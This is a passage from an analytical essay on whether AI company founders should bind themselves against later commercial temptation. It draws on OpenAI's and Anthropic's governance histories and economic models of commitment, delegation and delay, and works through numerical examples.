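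Brockman's private journal from the same year contains the line "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer questioned him about it in court and that Brockman testified his stake was now worth almost $30 billion. The journal confirms that he was thinking about money, but a single line chosen by an opponent's lawyers cannot show that money changed a particular decision.

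OpenAI published the "Honest Thoughts" email while it was fighting Musk in court, so it had an interest in making him look bad. But the email embarrasses OpenAI's president too, which makes its admissions more credible. Sutskever and Brockman hoped that an honest talk would help the company withstand "the very strong forces it'll experience". Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over.

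### The Charter and the late race

In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". He also wanted to try to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, with a duty to humanity. He listed both points under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called "our biggest tool". They therefore had a strategic use as well as a moral one.

A few months later, OpenAI made the fear of a race official policy in its Charter, which Willison (2026) says was first published in April 2018. According to TIME, most of it was written by Dario Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive. In the Charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It expresses concern that the last stage of development could become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions".

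OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years, and that it would work out the details case by case.

OpenAI's promise would let one of two careful companies stop racing, but it covers only rivals that OpenAI considers careful. If the rival looks reckless, the race continues just when a founder would feel most justified in hurrying.

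The Charter also leaves OpenAI's later leaders to judge whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to building AGI, because the founders set a standard in advance but named no outsider to decide when it applied. The leaders would judge the rival after years of competing with it, and they could easily find reasons to doubt its values.

Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI says it expects to need "substantial resources" and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. This comes closer to predicting distorted judgment within OpenAI, though the company does not say whose judgment might suffer.

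Altman was more direct about incentives in OpenAI's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. By then OpenAI had a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns. He wrote that the cap was partly meant to keep OpenAI from having an incentive to pursue unlimited value and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. The prediction is about "we", meaning the company, so it is an inference that Altman thought he himself might give in to that incentive.

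### Anthropic and the pressure to launch

Anthropic's seven founders made their company a public benefit corporation, a legal form in which directors may weigh a public mission alongside profit. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that this gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". The legal form does not determine who sits on the board, and directors chosen by investors might have little inclination to use that flexibility. In 2023 the founders therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees, with no financial stake in the company, would eventually elect a majority of the directors.

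Israel described the problem as deciding when to launch a model. A company gains a clear economic advantage from having the best model on the market for longer, but its safety researchers become more confident the longer they can test. He said Anthropic did not want to be "railroaded" into launching "a model that we're not sure is safe".

The word "railroaded" suggests pressure rather than distorted belief. People who feel railroaded still know that they have doubts. If the prospect of revenue had persuaded them that the model was safe, they would launch it willingly. Israel was also a lawyer rather than a founder, and he had a reason to present Anthropic's structure as well thought out. Investors and clients had asked him whether Anthropic could go through what OpenAI did in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman and then took him back.

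Amodei told TIME that the market handles many things very well, but that AI also has "externalities", meaning effects on people who are not party to a sale. His examples were models that act autonomously, threats to national security and economic disruption. His explanation did not depend on anyone's judgment failing either. A clear-headed executive could see all these risks and still take too many of them, because outsiders would suffer most of the harm.

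*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the trust, says Anthropic's founders believed that safety and social benefit "go hand in hand with profits and commercial success". It says they thought Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales. This is some evidence against the idea that the founders expected money to corrupt them.

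If safety and profit always went together, directors who cared only about profit would make safe choices, and the trust would be unnecessary. The founders probably expected the two to go together in general but conflict over particular decisions, such as a launch date. Morley and colleagues also mention an "increasing need for commitment as the company's technology grows more powerful". That may mean they expected the temptation to grow, or only that mistakes would do more harm.

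Believing that safety and profit go together could make a founder less cautious. The founder can always describe a commercially attractive launch as good for safety, and this will sometimes be true.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still thinks competition can improve safety. He says recruits tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and those companies then take more interest in it. But he calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and concedes that staying ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the whole field. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments and audits and limit the pace of development. These laws would bind Anthropic's rivals as well as Anthropic, so they fit a concern about racing.

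He sounds more confident about his own company's judgment. He believes that people can build AI safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise offers no protection if commercial success stops Anthropic's leaders from recognising evidence that should change their minds.

### Safe Superintelligence and later changes of mind

When Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, they said in their founding statement that their business model left safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". They planned to sell nothing until they had succeeded, so there would be no quarterly launches to disagree over. This was closer to avoiding temptation than to binding themselves to resist it.

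The founding statement mentions commercial pressure but no personal weakness, so connecting this plan with Sutskever's admission in 2017 that expected wealth had driven his decisions is an inference. The plan also left the later decision to the founders. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports an observation by the Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter about "mission guardians", people who choose their own successors and can put a company's mission above its investors' interests. Neither Sutskever nor Mira Murati, another OpenAI leader who left to start a company, gave guardians these powers.

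In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still liked being outside daily market competition, but that he might change the plan because building superintelligence could take a long time and he now saw more value in letting the public encounter powerful AI gradually. Both reasons are reasonable, but a company that simply wanted to start earning revenue could also give them.

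In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) makes it a principle that OpenAI must update its positions as it learns, and he promises to be open about when, how and why its principles change. He does not repeat the promise to stop competing with a rival, but he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

Critics of OpenAI's restructuring suspect that learning does not fully explain the company's change of position. In *An Open Letter*, Not For Private Gain points out that Altman told Congress in 2023 that OpenAI's governance safeguards were important to its mission, and asks why the same safeguards had become obstacles to that mission in 2024.

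Altman's own example is GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI hesitated to release in full because it was unsure of the effects on society. He now calls that worry "misplaced". The more cautious earlier self was mistaken here, and a permanent ban on releasing such models would have preserved the mistake.

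## When binding is worth the loss of flexibility

A binding rule prevents founders from later making a choice distorted by money or impatience. It can also prevent them from making a good choice based on better information, as a permanent ban on models such as GPT-2 could. Whether binding is worthwhile depends on how often each happens and how much is at stake when it does.

### What an extra option is worth

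Someone who trusts her later self never loses by having one more option, because she can ignore it. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and pick one option from it later. He assumed that adding options never makes a set worse, and he allowed two sets combined to be better than either alone. For example, someone booking a table for next week may prefer a restaurant that serves both fish and steak to one that serves only one of them, because she doesn't know which she will want. Kreps showed that people with such preferences behave as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes.

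Founders can value flexibility without being able to list what might change. Kreps later reinterpreted his theory of preference for flexibility as a model of unforeseen contingencies, and *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, by Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, extended it. A founder cannot say what he will learn about a model that nobody has built yet, but he can still value being free to respond to what he learns.

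Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, described people who gain from having fewer options. In the morning, a woman wants a vegetarian lunch, but she knows that at lunchtime she will crave a hamburger. She would rather go to a vegetarian restaurant than to one that serves both, even if she would resist the hamburger. Gul and Pesendorfer value a menu A as

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

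where x and y range over the dishes on the menu, u measures how good a dish is when nothing else is available, and v measures how tempting it is. Suppose that the vegetarian dish has u = 5 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 0 and v = 3. With both on the menu, she orders the vegetarian dish, since 5 is more than 3, but resisting the hamburger costs her 3 and leaves the lunch worth only 2. At the vegetarian restaurant, the same dish is worth 5.

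Even a founder with excellent resolve could want a binding rule to avoid a struggle over every launch. That struggle would be hard on the founder, but outsiders care mainly about whether the company releases a dangerous model, so this is a minor reason to bind a company.

In Kreps's model the diner is never tempted, and in Gul and Pesendorfer's the diner learns nothing between morning and lunch. A founder expects both to be tempted and to learn something, so he needs a theory that covers both.

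### A limit with freedom inside it

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) models this tradeoff with a person who divides a fixed sum between spending now and saving. Just before she decides, she learns how useful it would be to spend now, θ. Her earlier self wants her to maximise θU(c) + W(k), where c is spending, k is saving, and U and W are the satisfaction she gets from each. Her later self maximises θU(c) + βW(k), where β is less than 1 because of present bias. The two selves disagree only about how much the future matters.

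If an outsider could check θ, a contract could specify the right amount of saving for each value, and the person would lose nothing by binding herself. The dilemma arises because only the later self can observe θ. Amador and colleagues prove that the best rule then always includes a minimum level of saving. Under a fairly mild condition, that minimum is the only restriction, and the later self can choose any amount above it.

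The proof relies on the later self's most extreme spending requests. Some are so large that no value of θ could justify them to the earlier self, so refusing them loses no useful flexibility. The best limit is somewhat below the point where such requests begin, because requests just under that point are still nearly always excessive.

An example with invented numbers shows how strict the limit can be. A founder wants to reserve part of each year's research budget for safety. The value of product work relative to safety work is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, and both have diminishing (logarithmic) returns. The later founder gives safety only 0.8 of the weight the earlier founder does. When product work is most valuable, the earlier founder would spend 40% of the budget on safety and the later founder about 35%. The best rule is a minimum of about 44%. This is more than the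 earlier founder would want when product work is most valuable, because the minimum restricts the later founder in half of all cases and has to suit the average of those cases.

How much freedom to leave depends on the size of the bias compared with how much circumstances vary. In the simplest case Amador and colleagues give, θ has two possible values. If the higher is twice the lower, and the later self gives the future less than half its proper weight, the best rule fixes a single amount and leaves no discretion. They point out that their results also apply to disagreements between different parties, such as citizens who want to cap the spending of a government that likes spending more than they do. The results would apply equally to a founder who worries about a successor.

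When temptation is mild, a minimum alone is best for almost any pattern of circumstances. When it is stronger, and moderate reasons to spend are much more common than slightly stronger ones, it can help to also remove a band of options from the middle of the permitted range, because most people who would have chosen something in the band will spend less instead.

Sometimes an outsider can check the facts. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) adds an audit to this kind of model. If the audit costs little enough, the best rule is a limit with an *escape clause*. The later self can act freely up to the limit, and the clause lets it go further only if an audit confirms the need. Halac and Yared give Germany's fiscal rule as an example. Since 2010, it has allowed exceptions for natural disasters and for unusual emergencies outside the government's control.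 Parliament must approve both the exception and a plan for making up the excess. A company could similarly list the events that would justify an early release from its commitment and let an outsider decide whether one had happened. The dispute over Anthropic's promise to pause was later partly about whether rivals' progress should count as such an event.

### A worked example

A release is often a yes-or-no decision. If the founder alone knows the facts, his earlier self can only leave him free or forbid the release. A small model with invented numbers shows when each is better.

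Releasing a model brings a benefit B = 10 and, with probability r, a loss L = 1,000. The founder learns r just before deciding, and until then every value from 0 to 4% is equally likely. In his considered judgment, he should release the model when B is at least rL, that is, when r is at most B/L = 1%. His later self also feels a commercial pull c, so he releases it when r is at most (B + c)/L. The average results below count the benefit and the expected loss but not the pull, as the earlier founder would.

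| Who decides | Releases when the risk is at most | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| A founder with undistorted judgment | 1% | 1.25 |
| A founder with a pull of 5 | 1.5% | 0.94 |
| A founder with a pull of 10 | 2% | 0 |
| A founder with a pull of 20 | 3% | −3.75 |
| Nobody, because of a total ban | Never | 0 |
| A delegate whose threshold is half a point too low or too high | 0.5% or 1.5% | 0.94 |

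With undistorted judgment, the founder releases the model a quarter of the time and gains 5 on average when he does, or 1.25 overall. With a pull of 10, he also releases it when the risk is between 1% and 2%, and the losses there cancel the gains below 1%. A ban is therefore better than leaving him free only if he expects to tolerate more than twice the risk he now thinks acceptable. The factor of two depends on risks being evenly spread. If risks just above 1% were rarer than risks just below it, he could tolerate more than twice the acceptable risk and still do better without a ban.

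The same arithmetic applies to a founder whose beliefs become distorted. If he keeps his 1% standard but underestimates every risk by half, he will release models with a true risk of up to 2%, and the result will be no better than under a ban.

A founder who expects to be only slightly too eager to release models should not ban all releases. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, reaches a similar conclusion about everyday procrastination. He imagines someone with a one-hour task. The hour is worth $20 to her on average, but much more on some days than on others, and each day of delay costs her $5. She gives the future 0.7 of its proper weight, so she tends to put the task off. A binding deadline would cure this, but it might force her to do the task on a terrible day, and with these numbers she prefers no deadline. With other numbers she would accept a free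 deadline, but charging $5 for it removes most of the demand. Her procrastination harms only herself, though, and costs her a few dollars a day. A dangerous model could cause far larger losses, mostly to other people, so his result does little to justify a founder's refusal to bind himself.

In the example, even a delegate with mediocre judgment is better than a ban. Small errors do little damage, because they change the decision only when the benefit and the risk nearly balance. The delegate gets 0.94 if his threshold is off by half a percentage point in either direction, and he beats a ban as long as the error is less than a full point. A founder with a pull above 5 should prefer this delegate to himself, even if the delegate knows less about AI.

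An outside audit could work even better. Suppose the founder forbids any release unless an audit finds a risk of at most 1%, and makes a failed request slightly embarrassing. His later self will then request an audit only when he expects to pass, which is a quarter of the time. If each audit lowers the payoff by 1, the average result is 1.25 − 0.25 = 1, which is better than with the delegate. If each audit lowers it by 4, the average is 0.25, which is still better than with a ban.

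Real decisions differ from the example in ways that both strengthen and weaken the case for binding. Nobody can currently measure a model's risk to within half a percentage point, so an auditor may have to rely on rough signs and the founder's own account. The most capable models may be both the most profitable and the most dangerous, in which case the temptation to release is strongest when release would do the most harm. The example also treats each release as a separate decision, although one catastrophe could rule out all later benefits. On the other hand, a company can usually postpone a release instead of banning it forever, which keeps most of the benefit and gives the testers more time. The example also leaves out the legal fees of binding, the investors and recruits it may drive away, and any influence a credible ban might have on competitors.

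### If rivals would cause the harm anyway

Competitors change the calculation even if the founder can't influence them. If a rival would release a similar model regardless, some of the harm would happen anyway, and the founder might count only the harm his own release adds. If half would happen anyway, L falls to 500. A founder with a pull of 20 then releases the model whatever the risk, and the average result is 10 − (500 × 2%) = 0, the same as for a ban. If three quarters would happen anyway, L falls to 250, and leaving the founder free is better than a ban by 5. Considered judgment would also favour release at every risk up to 4%, so the commercial pull no longer distorts his decision.

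This is a strong argument for staying free, but it discounts the harm and leaves the benefit at 10. A rival's model would also serve most of the same customers. If the rival would provide the same share of the benefit as of the harm, a ban is again better than staying free.

| Share that would happen anyway | Founder with a pull of 20, discounting only the harm | The same founder, discounting harm and benefit | Total ban |
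|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.75 | −3.75 | 0 |
| Half | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| Three quarters | 5 | −2.5 | 0 |

A founder does worse when half the good and half the harm of a release would happen anyway than when none would, because he still feels the full commercial pull but feels responsible for only half the harm. If he argues that a rival would cause some of the harm anyway, he therefore has to explain what good his release would do that the rival's would not. He could answer that his model will be safer, but it isn't enough that his company will earn the money.

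### Whether to enter the race at all

In the worked example, a total ban has the same result as never founding the company. A founder who could trust himself only under a total ban might as well not start, unless the company would do some other good, such as safety research. If he stays out, he can still change his mind later, without investors or a fortune in shares to sway him. This leaves open why someone who expects to be corrupted would found the company at all.

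The usual reply is that others would build the technology anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Glover discusses this reply in an essay published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). In his example, a scientist who researches chemical and biological weapons admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Christensen (2020), in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the "inconsequence argument" when politicians use it to defend arms sales. After the Hong Kong police fired British-made tear gas at protesters in 2014, the British foreign secretary said that the police could have bought it from the United States.

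Even if a founder's entry makes no difference, that may not excuse him. Christensen recounts Victor Tadros's example of a soldier who is about to kill a villager and offers a traveller, Jim, some jellybeans to do it instead. The villager would be no worse off if Jim accepted, but Tadros thinks accepting would surely be wrong. A founder does not intend to harm anyone, and Christensen notes that the same is true of many arms exporters. But if the founder's only defence is that the harm would have happened anyway, he is still getting rich from something he thinks should not be done.

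AI founders have usually argued that the result will be better if careful people are among the leaders. This argument assumes the founder will still be careful when it matters, which someone who expects to be corrupted doubts. If he is right about himself, by the time of the dangerous launch he will be no better than the people he meant to keep from winning. He can make this argument for entering only if he has a binding device that he expects to hold.

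The argument also depends on his company taking the place of a worse one. A scientist who fills the only post in a weapons laboratory keeps a more zealous colleague out of it, but a new AI company does not keep other companies out. Google kept building AI after OpenAI started, and so did OpenAI after Anthropic's founders left. Each new company added a competitor, and Amodei has conceded that his company's efforts to stay ahead speed up the whole field.

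A modest effect of this kind can reverse the result in the worked example. When three quarters of the harm would happen anyway, rivals cause an expected loss of 15 without the founder. If he discounts only the harm, entering without binding himself gains him 5. That gain disappears if his entry makes the rivals hurry and raises the expected loss they cause from 15 to 20.

The belief that others will build the technology can also help make itself true. *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (Pomona College, 2021), a set of course notes on Glover, gives the example of a party that always loses. Each supporter can say that one vote makes no difference, but if some stop voting, others may be discouraged, and the party shrinks in a "spiral". A race could escalate in the same way. Altman proposed OpenAI partly as a counter to Google, and it then became a reason for others to hurry. Even without OpenAI, the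 field might have kept advancing, since Google already had the money, the researchers and the intention to continue.

The physicist Leo Szilard faced a similar choice over the atomic bomb. Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* describes his efforts from 1935 to 1942 to get the necessary research done. He feared, reasonably at the time, that Germany would build the bomb first. But Germany never came close, and Szilard had no control over the bomb once it existed. The United States dropped it on Japan after Germany had surrendered, although he had petitioned against its use.

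People can also join a company with partial protection, a middle course between staying out and joining without constraints. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic as an employee, says he will try to arrange his finances so that he can comfortably leave or see his shares lose value. He still recognises "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A commenter asks why he is taking shares at all, since refusing them seems a basic precaution for someone whose evaluations might show that a model is unsafe. Founders would find Carlsmith's precaution harder to copy, because most of their wealth is usually in the company and leaving would mean giving up control of it.

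A founder who argues that others would build the technology anyway should at least check whether that is true. Christensen argues that an official who approves an arms sale without looking at the evidence acts wrongly even if the sale turns out to make no difference. The official should start by presuming that the sale will make a difference, because buyers seldom choose a supplier who offers them nothing special. Investors likewise do not put billions of dollars into a company that they expect to make no difference. The founder also has to judge the matter when he badly wants to build the technology, and that desire may distort this judgment too. A Ulysses contract that he signs after founding the company comes too late to correct it.

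## Ways to bind oneself, and how well they hold

A founder who goes ahead and builds the technology still needs a way to bind themselves that will hold. Elster's chapter *Ulysses Revisited* (2000) lists the main methods: removing options, attaching penalties to them, delaying access to them, and avoiding learning that they exist. It also discusses changing one's own motives and giving the decision to someone else. Companies mostly have to use rules, which are easier to undo than the rope that held Ulysses.

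### Removing options

Removing a tempting option makes it impossible to give in to it later. Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, gives the example of Hernán Cortés, who sank his boats in Mexico so that his soldiers could not retreat. Cortés himself already preferred to fight, but he still took a risk, because he would have needed the boats if the campaign had gone badly.

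An AI company cannot easily bind itself by deleting a model, because the people who trained it know how to train another. OpenAI instead limited the financial reward. When it set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

The cap weakened the incentive to gamble on the very largest returns, but not the everyday incentive to hurry. Someone who invested $10 million could collect $1 billion before losing anything to the cap, and until then would gain as much from an early launch as any ordinary shareholder.

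This kind of device usually fails because the people who removed the option can restore it. Sánchez-Cuenca argues that rules are never fully credible, since they depend on people continuing to respect them. Article 79 of Germany's constitution forbids changes to certain other articles, but in his view parliament could amend Article 79 itself. OpenAI dropped its profit cap in 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. It said the cap had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not when there were many. That may be true, but investors also wanted the change, and SoftBank had made part of a large investment conditional on it.

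Sánchez-Cuenca also describes a tradeoff between making a commitment and making it last. If many people must agree before anyone can change a rule, many people usually had to agree to adopt it, so the most credible commitments are the least likely to be made. Founders have an advantage over governments because, when they set up a company, a handful of people can adopt a rule that later needs the consent of many others to repeal. This advantage shrinks with each round of investment, because new investors can ask for changes as a condition of investing.

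### Adding costs

A person can also leave the option open and attach a penalty to it. Sánchez-Cuenca imagines a dieter who authorises his boss to cut his wages by 5% for every kilo he gains in a month. The boss is a good choice because he profits from enforcing the agreement, so the dieter cannot count on his mercy.

Such penalties often fail because they are too small, or because the person who faces them can change the terms. In 1985 the US Congress passed a law that required automatic spending cuts if the government missed its deficit targets, which were meant to balance the budget by 1991. But Congress exempted important programmes, ignored small misses and changed the schedule in 1987, and the deficit in 1991 was $265 billion.

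An AI company could similarly deposit a large sum and forfeit it if it released a model before an outside auditor had approved it. Companies have mostly staked their reputations instead, by publishing promises such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. How much a company suffers for breaking such a promise depends on whether outsiders can tell and still care. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, recalls that Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 public offering. The motto had no legal force, and critics have since accused Google of abandoning it.

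Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined how companies behave when they have only their reputations to lose, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* From 2023 onwards, sixteen companies signed eight commitments, including testing models before release and protecting them from theft. The researchers divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked what each company had disclosed by the end of 2024.

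| | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, the highest | 83% |
| Average of the 16 companies | 53% |
| Apple, the lowest | 13% |
| Average for the security of model weights | 17% |

Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model.

Wang and colleagues counted only what companies published about themselves, so a company could score low without having broken its word. It may, for example, have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. A low score is also weaker evidence of a broken promise for signatories that hardly develop models, and for Apple, which signed only in July 2024. Several indicators, such as doing research on AI safety, cover things that a company might have done anyway, so a high score does not prove that a promise had any effect.

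The audit's clearest finding is that the White House set up no way to monitor the commitments and no penalties for ignoring them. Much of the wording was also too vague to tell whether a company had complied. A company that failed to protect its model weights could therefore expect to keep most of the credit for promising to do so.

### Creating delay

Some American states make people wait several days between buying a gun and taking it home, in case they are buying it in anger. Delay works here because the anger is likely to pass.

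A notice requirement can also help someone whose impatience is permanent, like the founder in the earlier example who gave everything after the present half its weight. If he had to give notice of a release one period ahead, both the loss and the benefit would lie in the future when he decided, so he would halve both and choose to wait.

Anthropic announced two delays on 30 November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, describes the first as a 14-day wait after the company trains any model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research on improving future models. The wait is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help to build their successors. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called the wait an experiment and said it might get longer. He recommends that a law start with 60 to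 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors.

The two-week wait is a weak but real precommitment, because it settles in advance what Anthropic will do on the day a useful new model is ready. But Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts, and it can end the experiment. Commercial pressure also won't fade in two weeks the way anger might, since the model will be just as useful and rivals just as close. The wait is therefore more likely to give testers extra time than to make executives calmer.

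The second delay postponed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it and that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions). This was restraint rather than precommitment, because Anthropic's leaders made a cautious choice at the time instead of limiting a later one. They also promised to extend the delay if they are dissatisfied with progress by January, but they will decide for themselves whether progress is good enough.

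In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the effects of both delays. He reports that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the automation of research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five. These are medians from a model with very uncertain inputs.

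Amodei, however, called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A delay can use up much of a company's lead and still barely change when dangerous models arrive. But Anthropic may lose less than six weeks' progress if its research continues during the delay. Investors did not seem alarmed, as the company's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading has many causes, but this was not an obvious case of executives defying the stock market.

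### Avoiding the temptation

One way to bind oneself is to remove a temptation in advance, as people do when they keep no biscuits in the house. Seneca writes that Julius Caesar found letters that other Romans had sent to his enemy Pompey, and burned them. Caesar was usually moderate in his anger, but he preferred not to find out whom he had reason to be angry with.

The closest arrangement at an AI company is to sell nothing, as Safe Superintelligence planned. But a company without customers has no income, so it has to keep its investors hopeful. By 2025 investors had valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion, which gave its founders a fortune to protect before they had a product. Meta tried to buy the company that year and, when that failed, hired Daniel Gross, one of the three founders.

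Avoidance usually fails in this way, because the temptation comes from a source that nobody blocked. It can also deprive a company of useful knowledge about how its models behave with real users, which it would get by releasing them, whereas Caesar lost little by not reading the letters. Sutskever gave a similar reason when he said he might change the plan.

### Changing one's own motives

A smoker who takes a drug that dulls nicotine cravings needs less willpower to refuse a cigarette. Similarly, a founder who wants to care less about money can give up her shares. Altman told the United States Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. Having no equity removed the most direct financial reason to hurry a launch, but he could still want to win, and he had investments in other companies that dealt with OpenAI.

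Founders more often keep their shares and promise to give the money away. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's founders have committed to donate 80% of their wealth, and that the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a fund for public benefit. How binding such a promise is depends on its legal form. The Giving Pledge, which Altman signed in 2024, describes itself as a moral commitment rather than a legal contract. The charity Founders Pledge asks entrepreneurs for a legally binding commitment to donate part of what they make when they sell their shares. An irrevocable transfer of the shares binds more tightly, because the founder no longer owns them. Any Anthropic founder who has taken neither legal step can still go back on the 80%.

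A binding pledge to donate shares changes a founder's temptation to hurry less than it seems to, because it weakens his selfish reason but gives him a more respectable one. Suppose he owns shares worth $10 billion, and postponing a launch would reduce their price by 10%. Without a pledge, the delay costs him $1 billion. If he has pledged to donate 80% of the shares, it costs him $200 million and the causes he supports $800 million. Someone that rich may barely notice the $200 million but care a great deal about the $800 million, and he can truthfully tell himself that waiting would take money from sick children.

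To remove the financial temptation, a founder would have to stop caring about the share price, for example by selling her shares early and donating the cash. Altman's 2015 plan to pay researchers in Y Combinator stock came closer to this than the pledges do.

### Delegating the decision

The best-known theory of delegation comes from monetary policy. Governments are tempted to raise output by letting inflation run a little higher than people expect. People learn to expect this, so the government gets the inflation without the extra output. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff proposed giving the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does and therefore resists the temptation.

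In a simplified version of the model, output (measured from its normal level) is π − πᵉ − s, where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected and s is a shock that averages zero. Society would like output to be k above normal and inflation to be zero, and it gives the two aims equal weight. The banker gives inflation a weight of a, so he minimises aπ² + (output − k)². Once people have learned what to expect from him, inflation is

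π = k/a + s/(1 + a)

The first term does no good because everyone expects it, while the second cushions the economy against shocks. A larger *a* reduces both. The losses below are society's, with *k* = 1 and a shock variance of 4, excluding a fixed loss of 1 that no banker can prevent.

| Weight the banker gives inflation | Average inflation | Share of each shock he offsets | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
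| 1, the same as society | 1 | One half | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.5 | One third | 2.47 |
| Infinite, so that nothing else matters | 0 | None | 4.00 |

In this example, the best banker puts slightly less than twice as much weight on inflation as society does. A banker who cares only about inflation is worse than no special banker, because he never responds to economic shocks.

By the same reasoning, a founder who expects to be too eager should choose a delegate who is somewhat more cautious than she is now but still willing to approve some releases. She could also choose someone who has the same priorities but nothing to gain from a launch. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are closer to this second kind. A delegate without shares helps if the founder's problem is greed, but if her problem is a race that would sway even an unselfish person, she needs the more cautious delegate that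 Rogoff's argument supports.

Delegation can fail in two opposite ways. A delegate who depends on the founder for information or for the job may approve whatever she wants, while an independent one may act against her. Sánchez-Cuenca treats this tradeoff as unavoidable, because the autonomy that makes the arrangement credible also makes it dangerous for the person who set it up. OpenAI's board showed both weaknesses within a few days in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman and then took him back.

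### What happened when people were offered devices

Economists have tested some of these devices on ordinary people. Two of the best-known trials took place at the Green Bank of Caraga, a small bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao.

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (*Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, 2006) surveyed 1,777 current and former bank clients and offered a locked savings account to 710 of them, chosen at random. Clients chose a date or an amount and could not withdraw their money until they reached it. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so the lock was its main attraction. Of those offered the account, 202 (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account, including those who declined, than in the control group.

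The sum was small, about $8 a person, but the result is good evidence that a lock can work. The account's escape clause was also well designed. Clients could withdraw early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move away from the area if they brought a hospital bill, a death certificate or an official's letter. Nobody used the clause in the first six months.

Ashraf and colleagues also found that women who showed present bias in a survey were more likely to open the account, as the theory of self-binding predicts. The same pattern among men was too weak to be statistically reliable. Some clients may have been guarding against other people rather than their own impatience, since a locked account also keeps money away from a spouse or from relatives who ask for loans.

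The second trial, *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010), tested a penalty with about 2,000 smokers, some of whom were offered a contract to quit. Those who signed paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If they failed or missed the test, the bank gave all their money to charity. Only 11% of those offered the contract signed it. Even so, the whole group offered it was 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass a surprise test after a year, when no money was at stake. Only about 9% to 15% of the control group had quit, so this was an improvement of more than a third.

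The contract clearly helped some people, but 66% of those who signed failed the first test and lost their deposits. They had deposited less than those who passed. Perhaps they suspected they would fail and limited their losses, or perhaps a larger deposit would have helped them pass.

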